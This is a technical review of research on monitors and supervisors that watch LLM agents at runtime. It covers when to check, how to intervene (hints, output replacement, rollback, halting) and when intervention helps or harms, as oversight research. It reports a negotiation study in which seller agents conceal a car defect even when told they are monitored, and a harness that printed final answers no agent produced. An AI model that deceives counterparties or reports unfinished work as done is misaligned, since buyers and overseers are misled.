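ADAPRA provides a rare direct test of how often to check. Its agent enters Kaggle competitions, where a leaderboard ranks entrants' predictions by accuracy. Naik and colleagues used 38 easier competitions, mostly with data in tables, and 54 harder ones that also involve images, sound, text and molecules. The agent runs on Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters, and the supervisor runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

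After a set number of turns, and again when the agent tries to finish, the program pauses the agent and starts the supervisor. The supervisor can read the agent's files but not change them. It can also search a log of the agent's actions and run its own code in a separate folder. It works through a list of criteria, such as whether the agent has compared its first working model with a stronger type of model. It estimates how likely the agent is to have met each criterion and how much that criterion matters at this stage.

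The agent sees only the important criteria that it has probably failed, each with a suggested fix. In an early version, the agent saw all the results, most of them positive, and its next action was much the same whether or not they included a failure. If the review at the end finds a failure, the agent gets one more round to correct it.

The list starts with 19 criteria. Naik and colleagues obtained 17 by having Claude compare stronger and weaker past attempts at the same competitions, and wrote the other two by hand. The supervisor can add criteria for a particular task.

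One example shows why the supervisor needs to run code. An agent had to sort voice clips into 12 commands, but a wrong file path made every test clip load as silence, and the agent labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown". Nothing in the trajectory indicated an error, so a monitor that read only the trajectory would probably have missed it. The supervisor found that the predicted probabilities were identical for every clip, traced the fault to the path and suggested the fix.

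To test the frequency of reviews, Naik and colleagues gave the agent one attempt at each of the easier competitions. The percentile is the agent's position on the leaderboard, where higher is better:

| Reviews | Mean percentile | Tasks above the median | Valid submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 55.3% | 94.7% |
| Every 5 turns | 52.7 | 60.5% | 100% |
| Every 10 turns | 56.4 | 65.8% | 100% |
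| Every 20 turns | 49.9 | 57.9% | 100% |

Naik and colleagues suggest that reviews every 5 turns interrupt the agent too much and reviews every 20 turns come too late. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. With 38 tasks, the difference between 5 and 10 turns is two tasks above the median, and the difference between 10 and 20 turns is three. They report no significance tests for these differences.

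Part of the improvement over no reviews may come from preventing invalid submissions rather than from the timing of reviews. Two of the 38 unsupervised attempts had no valid submission and counted as zero, while every supervised attempt had one. If those two had scored around the 50th percentile, the unsupervised mean would have been about 2.6 points higher, which is more than the whole gain from reviews every 20 turns. A single review before the agent finished might have achieved as much. Reviewing every ten turns is a reasonable starting point for an agent whose attempts last about 80 turns, as these did, but it hasn't been shown to be optimal.

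In the main experiment, the agent had five attempts at each task and could keep its files between them. The supervisor reviewed it every 10 turns on the easier tasks and every 20 on the harder ones, because its reviews accounted for most of the cost. The table gives the mean percentile of the best attempt:

| Supervisor | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| ADAPRA | 69.0 | 36.1 |
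| ADAPRA with the initial criteria only | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| ADAPRA without running code | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| DataPRM | 54.6 | 23.1 |

Removing the supervisor's ability to run code lowered scores by 6.0 points on the easier tasks and 4.3 on the harder ones, although the second difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077). Agents still did better with a supervisor that only read the files and the log than with no supervisor. This gain was significant on the harder tasks, but on the easier tasks it was significant only for the average attempt, not for the best one.

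The supervisor is probably a more capable model than the agent, so some of the benefit may come from its expert advice on data science. A monitor no better than the agent wouldn't provide that advice. Naik and colleagues also repeated the test with a different agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, making one attempt at each of the easier tasks. Reviews raised that agent's mean percentile from 36.9 to 44.7.

The supervisor can also repeat a mistake from one review to the next. In a competition to predict the strength of concrete, it added a criterion that the spread of the predictions should be at least 80% of the spread of the true values. At the accuracy the agent had reached, a well-calibrated model would reach only about 68%. The agent failed this criterion in every later review of its first two attempts. It tried the suggested fix, which increased its error from 12.12 to 12.18. A calculation that assumes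 independent errors would not account for these repeated false alarms, which all came from one bad criterion.

### DataPRM: a verdict on every step

DataPRM, the last supervisor in the table, is a 4-billion-parameter model that judges each step separately. It writes and runs code to check its judgment, then gives the step a score of 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it has a minor problem, or 0 if it has a fatal error. Naik and colleagues ran it every 10 turns on all the steps since the last review, so it paused the agent as often as ADAPRA did on the easier tasks. The agent scored 6.2 points lower with DataPRM than with no supervisor on the easier tasks, and 2.4 points lower on the harder ones.

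On the easier tasks, DataPRM gave 10% of steps a fatal score of 0, and 43% of its reviews contained at least one such step. Another 32% contained minor problems but no fatal ones, so the agent received criticism in about three-quarters of reviews. If fatal scores had been independent across steps, about 65% of ten-step reviews would have contained one. The lower figure of 43% suggests that they were clustered.

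Naik and colleagues don't report how many of these alarms were justified. Most of the zero scores were for errors in the code or analysis, including scripts that failed to run and references to missing files. The agent could often see these errors itself in the tool's output. Other zero scores were for repeating an approach from an earlier attempt.

This result shows that being able to run code isn't enough to make a supervisor helpful, and that frequent interventions can disrupt an agent that would have done better alone. It isn't a fair test of judging every step, because DataPRM is much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was designed to score complete trajectories afterwards. A stronger model might do better.

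DataPRM also shows the limits of checking an agent's work while it continues. Its reviews took a median of 126 seconds on the easier tasks, so an agent that takes 20 seconds per step would be six steps further along when the verdict arrived.

### SupervisorAgent: rules that decide when to check

A fixed schedule spends as many checks on healthy stretches of a run as on troubled ones. An alternative is to use inexpensive rules at every step and call a language model only when a rule applies. Lin and colleagues do this in SupervisorAgent, which watches systems where several agents work together. It calls the model when:

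- an agent delivers its final report to the agent that manages it
- a tool or a piece of code returns an error
- the last five tool calls are identical
- eight steps have passed since the last periodic check
- a tool's output is longer than 3,000 characters

These settings are for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and other tools. On other benchmarks, Lin and colleagues checked for three to five identical calls and ran the periodic check every four to six steps.

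The model receives the overall task, the agent's own part of it and a record of its recent actions. It can then take one of four actions:

- approve the step and let the agent continue
- add a hint to the end of the tool's output
- replace the output with a corrected or shorter version
- have another agent verify a fact or investigate an error

The model's available actions depend on what triggered the check. It can't approve a step that produced an error. If the trigger was repetition or the periodic check, it can only approve or give a hint, and if the output was too long, it can only replace the output. It can give at most two hints per subtask, so it can't keep giving them indefinitely to an agent that doesn't respond to them.

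The supervisor's option to approve matters because repetition is sometimes the right approach. The prompt describes the trigger as a reason to look, not proof of a problem. Its example is an agent on page 10 of a 13-page table, which should be left to finish. In one real task, an agent was paging through a company's 82-page blog to find a story from a particular date. The supervisor told it to search for the story directly, then approved its behaviour at the next check for inefficiency.

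In the invented date-format trajectory, the repetition rule would not apply, because each edit is followed by a test. The failed tests might not count as errors either, since the tool that ran them worked correctly. The periodic check at step 8 would send the trajectory to the language model, which would have a good chance of spotting the loop.

On GAIA, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for both the agents and the supervisor. The table gives the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, with the number of tasks worked out from the published percentages:

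| Difficulty | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (53 tasks) | 62.3% (33) | 62.3% (33) |
| Level 2 (86 tasks) | 53.5% (46) | 51.2% (44) |
| Level 3 (26 tasks) | 19.2% (5) | 26.9% (7) |
| All 165 tasks | 50.9% (84) | 50.9% (84) |

The supervised system solved two more tasks on the hardest level and two fewer on the middle level. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. When the system had three attempts at each task, the supervisor raised the total number solved from 102 to 104. There is no clear sign that the supervisor helped solve more tasks, but it reduced token use by about 30%.

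The supervisor increased the average time per task from 234 to 321 seconds. Nearly all of the increase came from rewriting long outputs, since the version without that function took 236 seconds. The other checks added almost no time overall, even though the agent had to wait for them. This is a strong argument for selective blocking checks when a builder wants a monitor that can intervene before the agent's next step.

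How well the rules work depends on the agent. Lin and colleagues found that an agent using the weaker Qwen3-235B set off the error rule much more often, through basic faults such as badly formatted tool calls. They warn that stronger models may set off the rules too rarely, because their mistakes are subtler. A confident error may produce no error message, repeated call or long output. The periodic check may then be the language model's only chance to find the error before the agent reports its answer.

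## What to do when the monitor finds a problem

The program that runs the agent needs a rule for responding to alarms. The mildest response is to log the alarm and let the agent continue, and the strongest are to halt the run or call a person. Stronger responses can prevent more damage, but they require more control over the agent and its environment, and they make each false alarm more disruptive.

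| Response | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | A record of the trajectory | The agent carries on with its mistake |
| Add a hint | Write access to the agent's context | The agent ignores a good hint or follows a bad one |
| Replace a tool's output | A position between the tool and the agent | The monitor removes or distorts something the agent needed |
| Undo and retry | Saved copies of the context and the environment | The agent repeats the mistake, or repeats an action that nobody can undo |
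| Halt | Control of the agent's loop | The run loses good work |
| Call a person | Someone with the time, evidence and authority to decide | The agent waits, and the person may still miss the fault |

### Logging and hints

A builder can safely try out a new monitor by only logging its alarms, which shows how often it would have interrupted. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial at Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent in their editor. The monitor only logged its alarms on one random part of the live traffic, and also gave the agent hints on another. It flagged 18.6% of its checks in the first group and 15.1% in the second, so the hints seem to have prevented nearly a fifth of the misbehaviour. The significance test treats all 8,032 checks as independent, although they come from only 1,470 trajectories, so the result is less certain than the reported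 p-value suggests.

The monitor gives a hint by adding text to what the agent's model reads next. Wink inserts a reminder, hidden from the developer, into the conversation. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) places a small program between the agent and its model. The program forwards each of the agent's requests, inserting at most one message. If the critic crashes or times out, the program forwards the request unchanged. With either design, the log should include the hints, or a developer who reads the trajectory later won't know why the agent changed course.

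Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 90.9% of the trajectories with one hint and 79.1% of those with several. A language model judged recovery by whether the flagged behaviour had stopped and the agent was making progress over the next 15 steps, so an agent could count as recovered without completing the task. The 90.9% is high partly because an agent that doesn't recover after its first hint is likely to get a second, which moves its trajectory into the other group. The rate across both groups is 84.9%. Some of these agents would have recovered without a hint, and some had already recovered when a delayed hint arrived. The benefit was more modest in a 15-day randomised test, where developers had to step in 4.2% less often per session when the monitor was on.

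Among the failed recoveries that Wink examined closely, the most common reason for failure, at 37%, was that the agent ignored the hint. Opera deals with this by following up on its hints. Each hint is a note that states one problem, the evidence for it, a correction and a fixed criterion for deciding when the problem is solved. Only one note can be open at a time. Later reviews check separately whether the agent followed the advice and whether that solved the problem, since an agent can add the suggested line of code and still fail the same test.

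Opera also checks each note before the agent sees it. A separate call to the critic model rejects notes that the evidence doesn't support or that repeat earlier advice, and a similar audit decides whether a note can be closed. With both audits, Opera raised the success rate of an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, compared with 2.6 points without them. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, removing the audits reduced the gain from 8.9 to 4.5 points. Mei and colleagues removed both audits together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects, but a builder can easily add a second call that tries to reject each note.

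A hint can also stop the visible behaviour without correcting its cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 34 of the runs, something in the system had responded to trouble, usually with a new plan or a retry, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent stuck in a loop replanned and tried something different, but kept the mistaken assumption that had caused the loop and soon began a new one. The sample contains only failed runs, so it would leave out any that a response had rescued. Even so, the pattern suggests that a hint should address the assumption behind the behaviour. In the invented date-format trajectory, "stop editing this setting" might send the agent to another setting in the same file, whereas "check whether the program reads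 this file at all" directs it to test the assumption behind its edits.

### Replacing a tool's output

Sometimes the agent reasons correctly from a bad tool result. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe agents that passed a placeholder, such as a dummy key for a map service, to a tool that then reported success. They also cite a test with deliberately faulty tools, in which agents reported the problem 91% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error message, but only 59% of the time when it returned a plausible but wrong value.

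A supervisor can correct such a result before the agent reads it, as SupervisorAgent does. The agent then can't tell that the text was changed, so if the supervisor drops an important line or misreads a number, the agent will treat the mistake as fact. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a milder design that keeps the original result and attaches a notice of what is wrong and which tools could help. The agent then decides what to do. For the map service, the notice might read "The key is a placeholder, so this result contains no real data." Attaching a notice seems a better default for errors, while replacing the result makes more sense for shortening very long outputs, provided the agent can still open the original.

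### Discarding or undoing an action

If the agent waits for the monitor, the program can discard a bad action before it runs. The monitor in *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reads the agent's proposed action and recent steps, then chooses between two responses. If the run is healthy or has only minor lapses, the action goes ahead and the agent gets advice for later steps. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the program discards the action, and the agent has to propose another after seeing the monitor's guidance.

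They tested this on the 300 programming tasks of SWE-bench Lite, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the monitor:

| Responses available | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 17.0% |
| Advice only | 35.0% |
| Discarding only | 38.0% |
| Both | 42.3% |

Either response alone produced most of the gain. The version with both solved 13 more tasks than the one that always discarded the action. That difference may be partly chance, because a version that checked every three steps solved 10 more tasks than the version with both, which was not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.24). Some of the benefit probably comes from GPT-5.2's knowledge of programming, since it is a stronger model than the agent. The gain shrank from 25.3 points to 4.7 when the agent was GPT-5-mini, which solved 48.3% of the tasks on its own, instead of Gemini.

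Undoing an action after it has run is harder. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its environment to the same checkpoint, because restoring only one would leave the agent with a record of its edits that didn't match the files. Without new information, the restored agent may well repeat its mistake, so it first writes down what it has learned, such as explanations it has ruled out, and takes these notes back to the checkpoint. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also sends the agent back with a lesson about what went wrong. Both give the agent a tool for going back, but a monitor could instead decide when to go back and write the lesson.

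Undoing only the last action will often not be enough. In the runs with numbered steps that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the original error came a median of 5.5 steps before the visible failure. A language model judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, it judged that the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and that a restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to check these judgments.

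A restore also can't recall an email or reverse a payment, and an agent that has lost its memory of the action may do it again. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the confirmation of an action was lost, and retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Ordinary software usually guards against this with an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving service recognise and ignore a duplicate request. But an agent may word its second request differently, so a key calculated from the text won't match. The program should record every external action outside the agent's context and check that record before allowing a retry. If the action has already happened, the remaining option is to compensate, for example with a refund, and that can fail too.

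### Halting and calling a person

Halting is appropriate when the next action could do serious harm or when hints have repeatedly failed. The program should then return a clear "stopped" status and save the partial work. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter ended 26 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, so anyone who read only the answer would have thought that the agents had finished.

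A person can resolve questions that a monitor can't, such as whether the user really wanted to delete the old backups. But people don't reliably catch what the monitor missed. In a study that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, 36 participants supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular problem. The alert should therefore include the proposed action, the evidence against it, what the monitor has checked and the decision the person needs to make.

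Nanda and colleagues suggest starting with nudges and moving to larger revisions of the plan if trouble persists. A builder could extend this by halting the agent or calling a person after a second nudge fails. Irreversible actions shouldn't go through these stages, because the agent may have already acted by the time the first nudge fails.

### What a hint should say

Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, tested whether a small critic can guide a larger coding agent if it gives only strategic advice. The critics have 4 and 8 billion parameters. They read the agent's trajectory every 5 or 10 steps and look for 12 kinds of error in three groups:

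- **Specification:** violating the task's requirements, stepping outside the agent's role, repeating steps, and continuing after the task is done
- **Reasoning:** misidentifying the problem, choosing the wrong tool, making up information, and misreading or failing to find information
- **Coordination:** losing focus, pursuing the wrong goal, forgetting earlier findings, and checking the work inadequately

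For each error it finds, the critic gives one sentence of evidence and one of advice. It then rates the run as on track, in need of correction or in critical need of intervention, and adds one or two sentences of overall guidance. Its instructions are to assume that the agent is on track unless there is clear evidence otherwise, and never to suggest code or say where in the code to look. After step 100 of the 150 allowed, it is also instructed to favour submitting any useful work, so that the agent doesn't lose that work at the limit.

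The critics first learned to reproduce critiques that Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, had written about other agents' trajectories. The 4-billion-parameter critic then trained on preference pairs, learning to make the better critique in each pair more likely. Gandhi and colleagues chose the pairs to reward correct and clear guidance.

The table gives the share of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that each agent solved. The tasks are real problems from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check whether the agent's patch works.

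| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B | 4B, critiques only | 4B, critiques and pairs | 8B, critiques only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
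| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 27.6% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

The best of the trained critics for each agent added 5.6 to 16.0 points. The untrained critic usually helped a little, but it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 20.4% to 16.8%. With that critic, the agent submitted a patch in 100% of runs, up from 95%, but found the right part of the code in only 47%, down from 57%.

An untrained 8-billion-parameter critic usually advised the agent to run the test script, whatever the agent's real problem was. Of its 354 alarms, 330 were for inadequate checking, and about a fifth of its replies contained invented commands. After training, it stopped inventing commands and gave more varied advice. In one task, an agent kept running a command that inserted several copies of the same method into a file each time. A trained critic identified the repetition and the unsuitable tool, and told the agent to rewrite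 the file another way. The agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later.

The results somewhat overstate the critics' benefit because Gandhi and colleagues ran each critic every 5 and every 10 steps and reported the better score, while the agent without a critic was not scored as the better of two settings. If each score varied by 2 points from run to run, picking the better of two would add about 1 point on average. That could explain the smallest differences in the table, such as the 0.6 points that preference training added for two of the agents. It can't explain gains of 10 points or more, and the smallest of the six main gains has a 95% interval of 2.8 to 8.4 points, which is also above 1 point.

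All six agents were weak without a critic, so the gains may be smaller for agents that already solve most of their tasks. The training tasks came from the same software projects as the test tasks, although no task appeared in both. On 300 tasks in other programming languages, the 8-billion-parameter critic helped each of two agents solve only six more tasks, a gain of 2.0 percentage points.

### When the critic writes the answer

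Gandhi and colleagues also tested how specific the advice should be by training an 8-billion-parameter critic on detailed critiques that could include exact commands. One agent solved 24.6% of tasks with this critic and 25.2% with the critic trained to give direction only. The other agent solved 12.6% and 13.8%. These differences are only three and six tasks, so they are weak evidence that direction alone is better. But the extra detail didn't help, probably because such a small critic can't reliably work out the correct code.

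Detailed critiques from Claude Opus 4.6 worked much better than its strategic ones, raising Qwen3-32B from 26.8% to 40.6% and Qwen3-Next-80B from 38.2% to 48.0%. But when Gandhi and colleagues examined 50 tasks with a critique every 5 steps, they found that the agent had often copied the critic's code. In 23 of the tasks, more than 30% of the lines in the final patch came directly from the critic, compared with one task when the critic gave only direction. In one successful run, the critic wrote out the old and new versions of a function, and the agent's patch reproduced them exactly. In a failed run, the critic suggested two designs, and the agent chose the wrong one and wrote 46 lines around it.

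Copying is fine if the builder only wants the task finished. But the strong model is then doing part of the work, so a fair test would compare the system with the strong model working alone. The monitor also becomes less independent. If it misunderstands the task, it can write a faulty patch and then approve it at the next check. The agent also acts directly on the monitor's mistakes, using all the permissions the agent has. Such a system is better described as two models sharing a task, and it needs a separate check of the result.

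The boundary isn't sharp, since some of the published critiques from the small trained critics include a file name and even a line number, although the critics were told not to say where to look. Opera's notes also specify the location and the required change. A more useful test is whether hints help when the critic knows no more than the agent. When Qwen3.8-27B acted as its own critic in Opera, its success rate on DeepSWE rose by 6.2 points, compared with 8.9 points when the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol was the critic. Self-criticism used extra computation but couldn't supply a stronger model's solution, so at least in this case, much of the benefit seems to come from reviewing the work at the right moment and following up.

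If a monitor should identify problems without solving them, its hints can include what is wrong, the evidence and what would count as a fix, while the agent chooses the action. A builder can check how well this works by measuring how much of the agent's final output first appeared in a hint.

### Warning the other party

A monitor can also leave the agent alone and warn whoever is dealing with it. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested this in simulated negotiations over a used car between two language models. The seller was told that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace, and was instructed to hide this. The buyer was given only the mileage, the asking price of $12,600 and the car's usual market value. The monitor, a model with 2 billion parameters, compared the seller's private reasoning with its messages. When it detected concealment,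 it sent the buyer an alert with an explanation before the buyer's next turn.

The alerts made buyers walk away more often in every pairing tested both with and without the monitor. With a 27-billion-parameter buyer and a 235-billion-parameter seller, walk-aways rose from 8 to 41 out of 100 negotiations. The study has no significance tests, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the two sides agreed, the price tended to be lower than without the monitor, although many buyers still paid well above what a car with that fault was worth. The smallest buyer, with 2 billion parameters, lacked the skill to use the warnings and accepted a deal in more than half of its monitored negotiations with the largest seller.

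Telling the seller about the monitor didn't stop the concealment. In the same pairing of 27- and 235-billion-parameter models, alerts barely changed, from 103 to 109, while walk-aways rose further, from 41 to 56.

Coffey and colleagues checked 60 alerts by hand and judged 50 of them correct. For the smallest seller, which often produced confused messages, they judged only 13 of 20 correct. They did not measure how often the monitor missed concealment. Every seller had a defect to hide, so the experiment can't show how many good deals false alerts would ruin when the seller is honest.

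This kind of warning has to come from someone who can see both sides, such as a marketplace operator, because a seller has no reason to show the buyer its agent's reasoning. The explanation in the warning can also reveal confidential information. One published alert quotes the seller agent's private reasoning about a masked shudder in the car, which tells the buyer about the defect. That may be justified when the seller is committing fraud, but the same monitor could reveal an honest seller's lowest acceptable price. An operator should therefore decide in advance what an alert may disclose.

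## When intervention helps and when it harms

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derives a simple rule for when the rescues outweigh the damage. In one experiment it reports, a critic with a very high AUROC made some agents perform much worse.

### The recovery-disruption rule

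Suppose an agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then attempts them again with a monitor that can intervene. Comparing the two outcomes for each task gives three rates:

- the failure rate *p*, the share of all tasks that the agent fails alone
- the recovery rate *r*, the share of those failed tasks that it completes with intervention
- the disruption rate *d*, the share of the tasks it completes alone that it fails with intervention

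Recoveries add *p*·*r* to the success rate. The agent completes a share 1 − *p* of the tasks alone, so disruptions subtract (1 − *p*)·*d*:

change in success rate = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

This is positive when *p*·*r* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*d*. Adding *p*·*d* to both sides gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, so intervention helps only if

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

Both rates depend on whether the agent completed the task. The 90.9% recovery that Nanda and colleagues report for Wink measures whether the flagged behaviour stopped, so it is not an *r*.

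In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, Vasudev's team tested an agent running on Qwen-3-8B. The agent failed on 89% of tasks (*p* = 0.89), and intervention rescued 12% of the failures (*r* = 0.12) and spoiled 56% of the successes (*d* = 0.56). The failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 0.82, so intervention should help. The predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. Intervention still helped despite spoiling more than half of the successes, because the agent succeeded on only 11% of tasks without it.

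In the pilot, the disruption rate *d* was nearly five times the recovery rate *r*, yet recoveries outnumbered disruptions because far more runs failed than succeeded. The published percentages fit 16 recoveries among 134 failed runs and 9 disruptions among 16 successful ones, over three rounds of the 50 tasks. Vasudev and colleagues sometimes mix rates with counts, for example when they describe having more recoveries than disruptions as *d*/*r* < 1. The counts show whether intervention helped on a given set of tasks, while the rates are for estimating what would happen at a different failure rate.

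The rule always holds on the tasks used to measure *r* and *d*, because *p* exceeds the threshold exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions. It makes a prediction only when a builder applies those rates to other tasks, and then it is less reliable. On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, the same agent failed 94% of the time. With the pilot's *r* and *d*, the rule correctly predicts a gain, but it puts the gain at about 8 points, while the matching intervention gained only 1 to 2.

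### A critic with an AUROC of 0.936

The critic in the main experiment has 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at HotPotQA and GAIA questions, labelling each step by whether the run eventually failed. Its AUROC was 0.936 on held-out tasks. Critics with 14 billion parameters did no better, probably because the training data had too little variety.

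The critic watched agents running on three models, each with a limit of 15 steps and three interventions per run. When it put the probability of failure above 0.6, the program did one of two things. It either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The warning didn't identify a mistake. The researchers tried both responses with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, which makes four versions:

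| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Best of four versions | Worst of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% (−2.3) | 49.7% (−7.3) |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% (0.0) | 66.7% (−3.6) |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% (−25.5) | 34.7% (−29.3) |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% (−4.4) | 8.9% (−10.0) |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% (−3.3) | 23.3% (−11.1) |
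| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% (−30.0) | 12.2% (−34.5) |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% (+2.8) | 6.9% (+1.1) |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% (+1.1) | 13.4% (−1.3) |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% (+0.5) | 15.3% (−0.8) |

The losses for MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA and GAIA are far too large to be due to chance. The largest gain, 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, is much less certain. Its one-sided *p*-value is 0.014, but a standard correction for testing four versions raises it to 0.056. The other two agents' losses on GAIA are also uncertain, because a test with 30 tasks can reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more.

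### Where the harm came from

Despite its high AUROC, the critic interrupted most of the runs that were going well. In one round of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly alone, and the critic used all three interventions on 78. At least 36 of those 58 questions therefore had three interventions. The AUROC may also be inflated, because the test steps came from only 21 tasks. The critic could have scored well partly by recognising hard tasks, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found with other predictors. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on AUROC, but it is weaker evidence about a monitor that rarely interrupts runs that are going well.

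In that round, intervention recovered 7 questions and disrupted 11. This gives an *r* of 17%, a *d* of 19% and a threshold of 0.53, which is above the agent's failure rate of 0.42. One disrupted question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Without intervention, the agent immediately gave the right answer, "gweilo". After three interventions, it answered in Chinese characters and failed. A recovered question asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums. The agent's first answer was wrong, and the interruptions led it to look up the right one. In both cases the critic led the agent to change its first answer, which helps only if that answer is wrong.

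To test whether the critic's timing mattered, Vasudev and colleagues also intervened at random moments, as often as the critic did. Qwen-3-8B answered 49% of the questions correctly with random interventions, 51% with the critic's and 57% with none. In the main experiment, the agent scored 54.7% with the same critic and settings, so the critic may be somewhat better than random. But the agent did not reach its unmonitored score at any threshold from 0.4 to 0.9.

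Nearly all the harm on HotPotQA came from interventions at the first two steps, when the agent often already had the answer. Allowing interventions only after step 5 gave 53%. On ALFWorld, however, allowing only late interventions removed the gain. The success rate was 5.8% with late warnings, the same as with no monitor, and 4.3% with late undoing. Blocking early interventions therefore makes most sense for tasks that the agent may finish almost at once.

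Repeated interventions also used up the agents' steps. One question asked which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*. Qwen-3-8B had the answer immediately, but the critic intervened, the agent started searching, and the search triggered another intervention. The agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax-M2.1's runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A higher step limit might have prevented some of these failures.

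A more detailed message doesn't reliably improve results. Replacing the standard warning with feedback written by the agent's own model raised Qwen-3-8B's score from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### Perfect prediction compared with a second attempt

A perfect critic would intervene only in runs that were going to fail. There would be no disruptions, and the gain would be *p*·*r*. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this ceiling on HotPotQA and compared it with another use of extra computation, which is to run each task twice and always choose the better result:

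| Agent | Success alone | Gain from undoing actions, perfect prediction | Gain from the better of two full runs, perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 7.7 points | 11.0 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 4.0 points | 11.0 points |

The second run, which gets no advice, rescues more failures than intervention does. Qwen-3-8B fails 43% of the questions, so a gain of 7.7 points means an *r* of 18%, while a second run rescues 26%. For MiniMax-M2.1, the figures are 11% and 31%. Part of any measured *r* is therefore luck, because some failed tasks would succeed on another try.

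Some successes would also be lost in a plain second run, without any intervention. Qwen-3-8B lost 2.3 points overall when the program undid its actions, so it must have lost about 10 points to disruptions, or 18% of its original successes (*d*). If the two full runs were both unmonitored, a plain second run would on average lose as many tasks as it gained, which is 11 points, or 19% of the original successes. Intervention therefore doesn't seem to have spoiled more of this agent's successes than chance would have. It did worse than a plain second run because it rescued fewer failures. For MiniMax-M2.1, intervention disrupted far more successes than a plain second run would, with a *d* of about 46% compared with 17%.

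Choosing between full runs is difficult too. When only one of two runs had succeeded, the critic picked it in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and only 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. The choice is easier for coding agents, because tests can often identify the better patch. The runs also need isolated copies of the environment, or the agent may send the same email twice. If a builder can choose reliably between runs and repeat them safely, a second run is a serious alternative to a monitor that interrupts.

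### Why other studies report large gains

The small critics that Gandhi and colleagues trained in *Steer, Don't Solve* raised agents' success rates by up to 16 points. Those agents failed 78–97% of the tasks alone, so they had few successes to lose. The paper doesn't report *r* or *d*, but its confidence intervals and *p*-values depend on how many tasks changed outcome, which makes it possible to work back to approximate counts for the 500 tasks:

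| Agent | Failure rate alone | Recovered | Disrupted | *r* | *d* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.91 | 40 | 12 | 9% | 27% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.80 | 45 | 14 | 11% | 14% | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.97 | 67 | 8 | 14% | 53% | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.78 | 96 | 16 | 24% | 15% | 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.80 | 88 | 16 | 22% | 16% | 0.42 |
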